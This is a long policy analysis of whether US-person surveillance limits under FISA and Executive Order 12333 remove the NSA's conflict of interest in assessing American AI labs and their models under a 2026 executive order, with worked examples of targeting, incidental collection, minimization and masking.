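# US-person collection limits and intelligence agencies' conflicts of interest in assessing American AI labs

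## Who assesses American AI labs, and why the law might remove the conflict

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and guards the government's most sensitive networks. In June 2026, President Trump also assigned it to help assess the models of American AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. An assessor here is a body that judges how secure a lab is or how dangerous its model is. The NSA is an unusual assessor because it also collects secrets and looks for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, and AI labs have many of both.

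One response to the worry about a conflict of interest is that intelligence agencies may not freely collect information on American companies. The limit covers "US persons", a category that includes citizens, lawful permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. The country also gains from protecting its lead in AI, so an American agency would seem to have little reason to harm an American lab. If both points are right, the conflict is mostly theoretical for domestic developers.

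### Two missions in one agency

The NSA divides its work into signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, which the agency collects from foreign sources for policymakers and the military. Cybersecurity means keeping attackers out of national security systems (roughly, classified and military networks) and out of the companies that build for the military. The agency also says it "enables computer network operations", a phrase that covers breaking into other people's networks. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

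The missions share staff, tools and knowledge. Someone who knows how foreign hackers work is better at stopping them, and the NSA recruitment page *Mission Is Just The Beginning* lists "combined defense and offense operations" among the things the cybersecurity side provides. The missions can also conflict. When the agency finds a vulnerability (a flaw in software, hardware or a procedure that an attacker can use), it can tell the owner, who will then fix it, or keep quiet and use it against a target, but it can't fully do both.

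An AI lab might still want the NSA's help to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies those files has the model. A lab that fears criminals can hire a commercial firm to attack its network and report the holes. A foreign intelligence service, however, can hoard vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, tap communications, put an agent on the lab's payroll, tamper with a server on its way to the data center, and take years over it. A commercial firm can't legally rehearse much of that, and it learns about foreign services' methods mostly second-hand, whereas the NSA learns about them by spying on the services themselves. The only bodies that could stage a realistic rehearsal are therefore probably the NSA and Cyber Command, some government laboratories and research centers that do classified work, and a few counterparts abroad.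 But the NSA's skill as a tester comes from its spying, and it could also use whatever it finds in a test for that spying.

### What the June order gives the NSA

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) sets up a procedure with several steps, all due within 60 days.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency for network defense) must develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well an AI model can hack. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting White House officials and CISA. It is slightly unclear whether that phrase means setting the threshold or applying it to a given model,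 but commentators have generally taken it to include the decision on individual models.

Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The section closes with a rule of construction that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

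The Congressional Research Service noted in a July briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results, and that storing so much sensitive detail in federal systems could attract attackers. The order also gives the NSA a role in a Treasury-led clearinghouse that finds and confirms software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs.

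It is hard to tell from outside how the framework works in practice. The White House had finished it by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. On December 6, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported without naming sources that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Two days later the agency denied that it was slowing technology down, in a statement to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating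 with AI labs against foreign threats*. The denial concerns "advances in technology" in general and largely leaves the report about particular models unanswered. The order creates no licence, but nobody outside the arrangement can check whether labs feel free to refuse.

On August 27, 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models", and added that the agency meant to use that access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether any had shared an unreleased model. His statement shows that the agency wants these models for its own work as well as for assessment,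 so it should not be read as a plan to inspect every lab.

### The civilian assessor

The Commerce Department has its own assessor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), though most writing about it uses CAISI.

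CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

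That record casts doubt on VandeHei's claim that, among federal agencies, only the NSA has the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. CAISI plainly does some of this testing, though not all of it alone. Evaluators from across government may take part, and Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. Intelligence staff may therefore be involved in evaluating a lab's models even if the lab deals only with CAISI, the civilian body.

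CAISI has no mission to collect intelligence, so it is the obvious alternative for anyone concerned about the NSA's double role. But the June order gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role in the benchmark and the framework. That same month, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to ask about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). According to VandeHei, its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Influence therefore shifted toward the intelligence agencies over the second half of 2026.

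### Testing a model and testing a lab

People often confuse testing how well a model hacks with testing how well a lab defends itself, though the two jobs involve quite different risks. To test a model, the tester gives it a simulated network, or a piece of software with a known flaw, and sees whether it can break in. To test a lab, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to steal the model's weights by getting into the lab's systems or by fooling or recruiting its staff.

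Executive Order 14409 covers the model test, but its third section does not provide for attacking a lab's own network, even with permission. This matters for the conflict of interest because a test of the defenses shows an agency how to get into the company, which an intelligence collector would want to know, whereas a model test shows what the product can do.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a companion document that Trump signed on June 5, comes closest to authorizing tests of a lab's defenses. Section 4(c) requires the NSA director and several cabinet-level officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. Those partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet personnel, doing joint security research, strengthening the physical and cyber security of data centers,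 and running "joint AI red-team exercises". Red-teaming means attacking something to test it. The phrase could refer to attacks on a lab's network or to more tests of what models do, and no definition in the memorandum settles which.

Evidence that the NSA has carried out such a test is thin. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of its renamed AI Security Center, promises "a hacker mindset to defense" and invites partnerships with industry, but does not mention trying to break into a lab. In September the agency helped labs through a public advisory. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese firms that had used the outputs of American models to train their own, and recommended countermeasures. In the December statement to Lotz, the NSA said that it was collaborating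 with labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", but did not mention testing the labs' defenses. The closest case on record is a report by Defense One, relaying the New York Times, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks rather than a lab's.

The authority arguably exists, but there seems to be no public account of its use. The absence of one is only weak evidence that the authority hasn't been used, because a lab would not publicize an NSA break-in and the NSA would not reveal how it got in.

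### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. A 2009 US Institute of Medicine report on conflicts of interest in medical research, education and practice defined one as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment or actions concerning a primary interest. Because the definition requires only a risk, a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if she prescribes impeccably. Likewise, an agency's clean record is evidence that any conflict did no damage, but it isn't evidence that the agency had none.

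For the NSA as assessor, the primary interest is an honest verdict on the lab or the model. The secondary interest is whatever the agency's other work could gain from the encounter. The OECD, in its 2003 guidelines for public servants, told three kinds of conflict apart, and although it had private interests in mind, such as money and family, the distinctions carry over to an agency with two official missions:

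- An actual conflict exists when an official already performs a duty that the secondary interest could improperly influence.
- A potential conflict exists when the official has the interest but not yet the duty. It would become actual if the official took the duty on.
- An apparent conflict exists when outsiders could reasonably think that an interest might sway the official, though in fact it could not.

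On the public evidence, the NSA already has duties in assessing models, so any conflict of interest there is either actual or merely apparent. If it has not yet tested a lab's defenses, the conflict in that kind of test is potential. The claim that US-person limits remove the problem implies that the conflict is only ever apparent, meaning that it looks bad but the NSA's interest cannot affect its judgment.

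"Dispose of" is also ambiguous. Suppose an accountant audits a company and owns shares in it. The accountant could sell the shares, which would remove the secondary interest. Or the accountant could keep them while a colleague with no stake makes every decision that affects their price, so that the interest remains but the accountant cannot act on it. Or the accountant could continue as before while an inspector reads every file, so that the accountant could still act on the interest but someone would detect it. Each of these might count as neutralizing the conflict, but they give very different amounts of reassurance. Detection works only as well as the inspector does, and only if the accountant minds getting caught.

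### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case that the NSA's conflict is mostly theoretical for American labs goes like this:

1. American AI labs are US persons.
2. The rules bar intelligence agencies from targeting US persons, with narrow exceptions, and filter what the agencies pick up about them incidentally, while targeting somebody else.
3. The agencies obey the rules.
4. The national interest in AI leadership leaves an agency no motive to exploit an American lab.
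5. The conflict consists in the temptation to collect on the lab.

Therefore the conflict is mostly theoretical.

The premises give two independent reasons to think the law removes the conflict. If premises 1 to 3 all hold, the agency cannot act on its interest, or would at least risk detection if it tried. If premise 4 holds, the agency has no motive, and so no secondary interest to neutralize, whatever the rules provide. A critic must therefore either show both that the rules have gaps and that a motive remains, or reject premise 5, on which both reasons depend. If the conflict includes something other than collecting on the lab, even perfect rules against collection would not remove that part.

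The argument has some initial plausibility. The White House memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collection on foreign AI technologies, and it forbids unlawful surveillance with American AI. The June order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. These statements of purpose prove little about conduct, but they do direct the agencies to collect abroad and protect American interests at home, as premise 4 requires.

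Premise 5 looks the most open to objection. The NSA director decides which models count as covered, and developers are then asked to share those models. The director's deputy wants access to all of them. The agency therefore has some reason to define covered models broadly, and doing so would involve no interception or targeting, so a rule about US persons would not apply. The effect is limited because sharing is voluntary and a lab can in principle refuse, and a low threshold may also be prudent. Still, the agency's secondary interest in getting access could influence its primary judgment about which models to cover, even if it has no temptation to spy.

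### Who holds the view

Nobody appears to have published the five-premise argument in this form. The NSA's statement to Lotz comes closest to premise 4. The agency calls the labs' technology the most consequential of the era and says that its collaboration keeps that technology secure and lets companies develop it "at full speed with confidence". The agency is claiming that it and the labs share goals, and it does not base that claim on the limits on collection.

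More has been published on the opposing side, though mostly on other grounds. Horizon describes a debate about housing evaluation inside an intelligence agency, in which OpenAI and others favour a civilian agency. The day after the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had practical reasons: CAISI already had sophisticated tests and a working relationship with the labs, and companies might be unsure how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory for the most capable models but give it no power to approve or block a release, according to the passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A company may prefer an assessor that cannot block its releases, and OpenAI's preference for CAISI does not by itself establish a case against the NSA. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting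 on a framework of this design, observed that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The most developed criticism of the NSA's role is a policy memo that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and makes the final call under it, with no outside body able to catch a mistake. The government could then delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The memo does not discuss spying on the labs. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report to the NSA director, who would still decide. These centers would provide the independence the memo calls for, because they take no money from AI developers. But the agencies that the order puts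 in charge also sponsor the centers, so the remedy would do much less for a lab worried about the NSA itself.

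## What the limits on collecting information about US persons say

A statute and a presidential order set the main limits on what US intelligence agencies may collect about US persons. The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) put wiretapping and similar surveillance inside the United States under a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges hear the government's requests in secret, usually with nobody present to argue for the target. *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, governs intelligence activities generally and is the main authority for collection abroad, most of which FISA does not cover.

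The order leaves the details to procedures that the agencies or their parent departments write and the Attorney General approves. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it works under that department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities and a 2021 annex on signals intelligence. If the order conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails, because under section 2.8 nothing in the order authorizes a violation of the Constitution or a statute. A president can therefore loosen the order, but not FISA, without Congress.

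### Who counts as a US person

The order and the statute define US persons in nearly the same way.

| | Executive Order 12333 | FISA |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Citizens, and foreigners whom the agency knows to be permanent residents | Citizens and lawful permanent residents, whatever the agency knows |
| Unincorporated associations | Those made up substantially of citizens or permanent residents | Those with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents |
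| Companies | Those incorporated in the United States | Those incorporated in the United States |
| Exception for foreign control | Companies that a foreign government directs and controls | Companies and associations that are part of a foreign government or a foreign faction, or that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls |

The difference over foreign control would affect the status of a front company, such as a Delaware-chartered software firm that a foreign ministry secretly runs. The firm is not a US person under the order, because foreign government control is enough to exclude it, but it is still one under FISA, because no government has admitted to the control. The court could nevertheless approve surveillance of the firm, because FISA separately defines a "foreign power" to include any entity that a foreign government directs and controls, openly or not.

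An ordinary AI lab doesn't raise this problem, because a company meets both definitions as soon as it incorporates in Delaware, and neither definition has an ownership test. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its investors. A minority stake gives a fund some votes and a share of the profits, which is far less than directing and controlling the company. Even a foreign majority owner would not trigger the exception if it were a private person or firm, since only control by a government counts. The order sets no percentage at which a government's influence becomes control, so a sovereign fund that held most of the votes would be a hard case, but no leading American lab is close to that.

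The Defense Department's manual helps labs further by requiring the department's staff to treat a person or organization in the United States as a US person unless they have specific information to the contrary. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for the parent company, but not for subsidiaries it incorporates abroad.

### Choosing a target

Whether a US person's information ends up in an intelligence report depends on different rules at each of five stages: targeting, acquisition, retention, querying and sharing. Suppose an engineer at a Delaware lab e-mails a manager at a chip-packaging firm in Malaysia about a late shipment of servers and mentions that the lab can't yet patch a flaw in the software that controls those servers. The NSA suspects the manager of helping a foreign intelligence service and wants to read the manager's e-mails.

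If the NSA wanted to target the lab itself, inside the United States, it would need a court order under Title I of FISA. A federal officer first writes an application, which the Attorney General must approve. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what goes into it:

- the target's identity, if known, or a description
- a sworn statement of why the officer believes that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that it uses the line or server in question
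- the information sought and the kinds of communication to be monitored
- procedures for limiting what the agency does with information about US persons
- how long the surveillance will last

A judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Probable cause is a reasonable factual basis, more than suspicion but less than proof.

That test is narrower for a US person than the phrase "agent of a foreign power" suggests. FISA has one list of agents that covers only foreigners, who can qualify just by working in the United States as employees of a foreign government. A US person has to fall under a stricter list, most of which requires the person to act knowingly. It covers clandestine intelligence gathering for a foreign power that may break American criminal law, sabotage, terrorism, entering the country under a false identity for a foreign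 power, and helping others do these things. Selling chatbot subscriptions to a foreign health ministry doesn't make a lab an agent of that ministry's government.

The Malaysian manager is much easier to target. Under Section 702 of FISA, the NSA could obtain the manager's messages from an American e-mail provider without an individual court order. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification with procedures for targeting, minimization and querying. The court reviewed the procedures, not the list of targets, and could approve the program for up to a year. An NSA analyst then decided whether a person was reasonably likely to be a foreigner abroad and to have foreign intelligence. This approach suits large-scale surveillance. Officials estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the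 warrant dispute* (2026), a digest from a privacy news site.

Section 702 prohibited the agencies from targeting a US person anywhere in the world or anyone known to be in the United States. It also prohibited reverse targeting, which here would mean targeting the manager as a pretext for reading the engineer's mail. That second prohibition depended on the purpose of the targeting. If the NSA really wanted information about the manager, the prohibition did not apply, even if the analyst also welcomed information from the lab.

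The NSA could also intercept the manager's mail outside the United States under Executive Order 12333. If the target is a foreigner abroad, neither a judge nor the Attorney General has to approve that particular target. But if an agency wants to use a technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, either inside the country or against a US person abroad, Section 2.5 lets the Attorney General approve it. The Attorney General must first find, in each case, probable cause to believe that the technique is directed against a foreign power or its agent. This resembles the FISA test, but a member of the president's cabinet applies it instead of a judge.

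### Acquiring the message

The NSA copies the manager's mail and collects the engineer's message along with it. This is called incidental collection because the engineer was not the target, though the agency may well have expected to pick up such messages.

Section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect information about US persons only under approved procedures, which must permit the collection of ten kinds of information. The section is mainly a list of permissions, some of which include limits. Several could apply to an AI lab, including those for public information, information given with consent, details about people an agency might recruit as sources, and satellite or aircraft images "not directed at specific United States persons".

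The most important entry covers foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations". The word "such" refers to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so information about a company has to qualify as one or the other. The order defines foreign intelligence broadly, as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations and persons, as well as international terrorists. A lab's dealings with a foreign supplier can easily fit this definition, and so can a foreign government's attempt to steal the lab's model weights.

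The same paragraph gives the FBI the main job of collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States. Other agencies may collect it there when they seek "significant foreign intelligence", but not for the purpose of acquiring information about the domestic activities of US persons. This restriction is the order's best protection for a domestic company. The NSA, for example, could not collect intelligence in the United States to find out how a lab was training its next model in Texas.

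How far this protects a lab depends on which of its activities are domestic. The order does not define the term, but the Defense Department's procedures have treated domestic activities as those that take place in the United States without a significant connection to a foreign power, organization or person. A leading lab may have foreign investors, buy chips made in Taiwan, employ foreign researchers and sell to customers in dozens of countries. Training a model is surely domestic, but negotiating with a Gulf state over a data center probably isn't. A government lawyer could argue either way about many activities between those two.

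Section 2.4 requires agencies to use the "least intrusive collection techniques feasible" inside the United States or against US persons abroad. If the NSA could learn what it needed by asking the lab, it should ask before considering surveillance. The requirement ranks collection methods but does not bar agencies from collecting any particular information. The word "feasible" also leaves room for judgment, since asking a company about a suspect in its supply chain might tip the suspect off.

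In its 2016 manual, the Defense Department closed a loophole in the definition of "collected." Its 1982 regulation had not counted electronic data as collected until someone processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could hold a large store of intercepts and say it had not yet collected them. Under the manual, the department collects information when it receives it, whether or not anyone reads it, so the protections for US persons begin earlier.

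### Keeping and searching it

Once the NSA has the engineer's message, minimization rules limit what it can do with it. FISA requires the Attorney General to adopt specific minimization procedures for each kind of surveillance, and the core of its definition of those procedures has three parts.

The procedures must "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of certain information. Agencies therefore only have to keep acquisition and retention low, while the language on sharing is stricter. The protected information is "nonpublicly available information concerning unconsenting United States persons", which excludes a lab's published research and anything the lab agrees to share. The procedures must also be "consistent with the need of the United States" to obtain, produce and share foreign intelligence. They therefore balance privacy against intelligence value,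 and the more useful a message is as foreign intelligence, the stronger the case for keeping it.

The engineer's message would probably pass that test because it shows what a suspected foreign agent knows about an American lab's servers, which has obvious value for counterintelligence. An e-mail from the same engineer to the manager about a child's birthday would have no such value, and an analyst who recognized this would have to discard it or leave it unused until it expired.

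A 2014 statute generally bars agencies from keeping private communications, including those nobody has evaluated, for more than five years if they were acquired without the consent of a party. The exceptions include foreign intelligence, evidence of crime, and communications in code or cipher. Encryption makes an AI lab's traffic hard to read, but under the last exception it also gives an agency a reason to keep the intercepted copy for longer.

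An analyst could find the engineer's message by reading the manager's mail or by searching the database for the lab's name. Part 2 of the order has rules for collecting, retaining and disseminating information, but the rules on searching what an agency already holds come from elsewhere. For Section 702 data, the court must approve the querying procedures as consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. A query must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and NSA lawyers must approve in advance any use of a US person's name or address to search the contents of messages. For signals intelligence that the NSA collects under the order, the 2021 annex generally requires consent, the Attorney General's approval or one of several narrower grounds before an analyst deliberately searches for a US person's communications.

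Because companies are US persons, these rules cover a search for a lab's name or e-mail domain. They do not require a warrant for a foreign intelligence search of Section 702 data. They also do not stop an analyst from finding the lab's messages by searching for the Malaysian manager, since that search uses a foreigner's name.

### Passing it on

The NSA usually "masks" US persons in its reports, so an AI lab would appear as "a US company". A reader in another agency who needed to know which company could ask the NSA for the name. FISA allows the name to appear if it is necessary to understand the foreign intelligence or assess its importance. A report on foreign spies trying to steal from an AI lab is hard to use without knowing which lab, so readers would often get the name. FISA also allows agencies to keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement.

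Masking also may not conceal the identity of a company with famous products. Under the NSA's published minimization procedures for Section 702, referring to a product by its brand name does not count as identifying a US person. On that wording, a report could name ChatGPT when describing how a foreign ministry uses it, even though readers would know which company makes it.

Section 2.3 lets agencies share information so that the recipient can decide whether it is relevant, but they can share signals intelligence this way only under special procedures. In January 2017, the Attorney General approved procedures that allow the NSA to share unprocessed intercepts with other intelligence agencies, which must apply protections similar to the NSA's own. More people can therefore search the intercepts, but the rules on searching still apply.

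### The law after June 2026

A sunset clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, on June 12, 2026. Collection under Section 702 has continued because the transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA court approved another year of surveillance in March 2026. In April, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the government to publish the court's order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

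Until then, the old limits still apply to that collection, and the court still oversees it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition rules preserve providers' duty to obey and their immunity from lawsuits, though some commentators thought providers might refuse to cooperate after the repeal. The court faced a similar question in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and held that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry.

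If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue without court involvement. In a June 6 letter, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to prepare by having the agencies identify which targets they might lose, look for other ways to reach them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. No such order appears to have come out by early December.

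An executive order could fill only part of the gap, because it cannot lawfully permit domestic surveillance that FISA forbids. But it could encourage agencies to collect more from cables and networks overseas, where the president's own rules apply without review by a judge. The repeal might therefore protect US persons more from domestic surveillance but less from collection overseas.

Congress has spent the autumn debating whether to bring back Section 702. In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA asked for its renewal (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*). Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence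 Committee, wanted Congress to act before newly elected members arrived in January, because he expected them to insist on "a very different 702". Warner also pressed for a renewal before then (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

The opponents mostly want reform. Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from that group and 26 others against using the defense bill. Many of the signatories want agencies to get a warrant before they search the data for Americans' communications. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require such a warrant, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. Under the warrant rule, an agency could still collect the engineer's e-mail, but it would need a judge's approval to search for it by the lab's name, unless an exception applied.

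The outcome was still undecided on December 7. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) listed renewal only as a possible part of a large year-end package in the Senate. House leaders reportedly preferred a funding bill with nothing else attached.

### What an agency could not lawfully do to a lab

The argument's second premise is that the rules bar agencies from targeting US persons and require them to filter what they pick up incidentally. This premise is strongest for a lab's own American network. Suppose the NSA wanted to know how well a lab's next model was doing and considered tapping the fiber between two of the lab's US data centers.

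FISA would almost certainly treat the tap as electronic surveillance. If a telephone company supplied the fiber, the tap would acquire a "wire communication" to or from someone in the United States, inside the country and without either party's consent. If the lab owned the fiber, the traffic might not be a wire communication, because the term requires a common carrier, roughly a company that carries communications for the public. But FISA's definition of electronic surveillance also covers monitoring devices in the United States wherever people reasonably expect privacy and the police would need a warrant, and a lab's private network seems a clear example.

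The NSA would then need a Title I order. An exception lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance for up to a year without a court, but it covers only channels used exclusively by foreign powers and property that they openly control. There must also be no substantial likelihood of picking up a US person's communications. In an emergency the Attorney General can approve surveillance before going to the court, but must believe that the facts would justify an order and must apply for one within seven days. So the government would have to show probable cause that the lab was a foreign power or its agent, and curiosity about an unreleased model would fall far short of that standard.

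Other routes to the same information are also blocked or narrow:

- Copying the model weights from the lab's servers would count as either electronic surveillance or a physical search. FISA has a parallel title for physical searches with the same probable-cause test, and section 2.4 of the order reserves nearly all searches without consent inside the United States for the FBI.
- Placing an undercover employee at the lab would run into section 2.9. An agency normally has to disclose the person's affiliation to suitable officials of the organization. Approved procedures can allow exceptions, but only if the secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. The undercover employee could not try to influence what the lab does, except on behalf of the FBI in a lawful investigation or where the organization consists mainly of foreigners and appears to act for a foreign power.
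- Asking a British or Australian agency to spy on the lab would breach section 2.12, which forbids agencies to request anybody to do what the order forbids them to do themselves.

These limits differ in whether a lab could enforce them. FISA makes unlawful surveillance a crime and allows victims to sue, but a company can't sue over a tap it never finds out about. Under section 3.7, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A lab that discovered a breach of the order but not of FISA would have to rely on inspectors, Congress or the president to act.

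Even with those weaknesses, the limits give labs substantial protection. Intelligence agencies have no lawful way to do the things that would harm a lab most directly, such as stealing its weights or reading its internal traffic inside the United States, unless the lab is working with a foreign power. An NSA employee who proposed such an act would need a false affidavit or colleagues willing to break the law.

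### Where the protection ends

How much these limits protect an American AI lab depends on whom the agency targets, where it collects and what method it uses. If any of these changes, the lab may lose much of that protection.

Which rules apply depends mostly on location. FISA covers the deliberate targeting of a known US person in the United States, even when the tap is overseas. But if the NSA taps a foreign cable to watch foreigners and a lab's traffic happens to cross it, the interception generally falls outside FISA's definition of electronic surveillance. Only the executive order and its procedures then limit the collection. Once existing orders expire, the repeal of Title VII also removes the separate requirement for a court order to target US persons who are abroad.

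An agency can also collect information without intercepting communications. The Defense Department's manual counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it, and data brokers sell a lot of it, including the movements of mobile phones. The coalition that opposes a quick renewal of Section 702 also wants Congress to stop agencies from buying such data about Americans. Section 2.7 of Executive Order 12333 lets agencies sign contracts with American companies without revealing that they are the customer. An agency could therefore buy access to a lab's model through another firm and study it as any customer might, subject to other laws and perhaps to the lab's terms of service.

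The rules may be looser still for a lab that sells directly to an intelligence agency. Section 2.4 generally forbids agencies other than the FBI to follow US persons inside the United States, except for an agency's present and former contractors and their employees. Section 2.3 has a similar exception for collecting information needed to protect intelligence sources and methods. Both exceptions seem designed for people who handle secrets, and the manual limits them to suitable purposes. But their plain wording could cover a lab with an NSA contract, which is a concern because many labs want government business.

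The rules also protect information *about* US persons, but what an agency learns from a lab may be about something else. The NSA could remove the lab's name, the engineer's name and every detail of the shipment from the engineer's e-mail and still know about an unpatched flaw in software that runs servers around the world. Arguably, that is a fact about the software, not the lab. If so, minimization would do little to stop the NSA from using the flaw against foreign networks, and the lab, which runs the same software, would stay exposed for as long as the NSA kept the flaw secret.

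## Incidental collection and the messages of a lab's foreign users

An American lab's messages can end up in the NSA's databases even if the agency follows the rules. The lab's staff write to foreigners, and its foreign customers type questions and paste documents into its products. Some of these foreigners may be targets. The US-person rules give the staff's e-mails some protection but protect the customers' conversations much less.

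### From an inbox to an intelligence report

Suppose a researcher at a San Francisco lab sends three e-mails in a week to a former classmate, now an engineer in Moscow at an AI company that supplies the Russian army. The first discusses benchmarks and accidentally reveals that the lab's unreleased model does badly on long documents. The second arranges a dinner. The third contains the password to a server where the two keep an old open-source project.

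The NSA can target the engineer under Section 702 only if it expects to obtain foreign intelligence on a topic the surveillance court has approved. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four topics: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. AI isn't a topic of its own, though the court's March 2026 approval is still secret and could have added one. Skill at training models therefore doesn't make a foreign engineer a target, but this engineer's work for the Russian army probably does.

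The NSA then "tasks" the engineer's e-mail address, which means that the American company running the account must hand over messages sent to and from it, including the researcher's three e-mails. The NSA may not collect a message between two of the lab's employees that merely mentions the engineer's address, and it must destroy any it collects by mistake.

The minimization rules govern what happens to the three e-mails. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) dates from July 2024. ODNI (2025) released a newer set in September 2025, and the court may have approved another in March 2026, so some of the following details may have changed.

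Because the engineer is abroad, all three e-mails are "foreign communications", which get weaker protection than domestic ones. An analyst must destroy information about a US person once they recognize that it is "clearly not relevant" to the purpose of the collection and isn't evidence of a crime. The word "clearly" favors keeping information. The dinner e-mail, for example, looks private, but it also shows where a Russian defense engineer will be on a certain evening. An analyst also has to read an e-mail before recognizing it as irrelevant, and messages that nobody reviews can stay in the database until five years after the court-approved certification expires, which can be nearly six years after the NSA collected them.

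The researcher gets more protection if the dinner is in San Francisco. Once the NSA learns that the engineer is in the United States, it must stop collecting and treat anything it acquired during the visit as domestic communications. It must promptly destroy each message unless its director decides in writing to keep that specific message. The director can keep a message only if it contains significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, or concerns a security vulnerability in a government system or an imminent threat to life or property.

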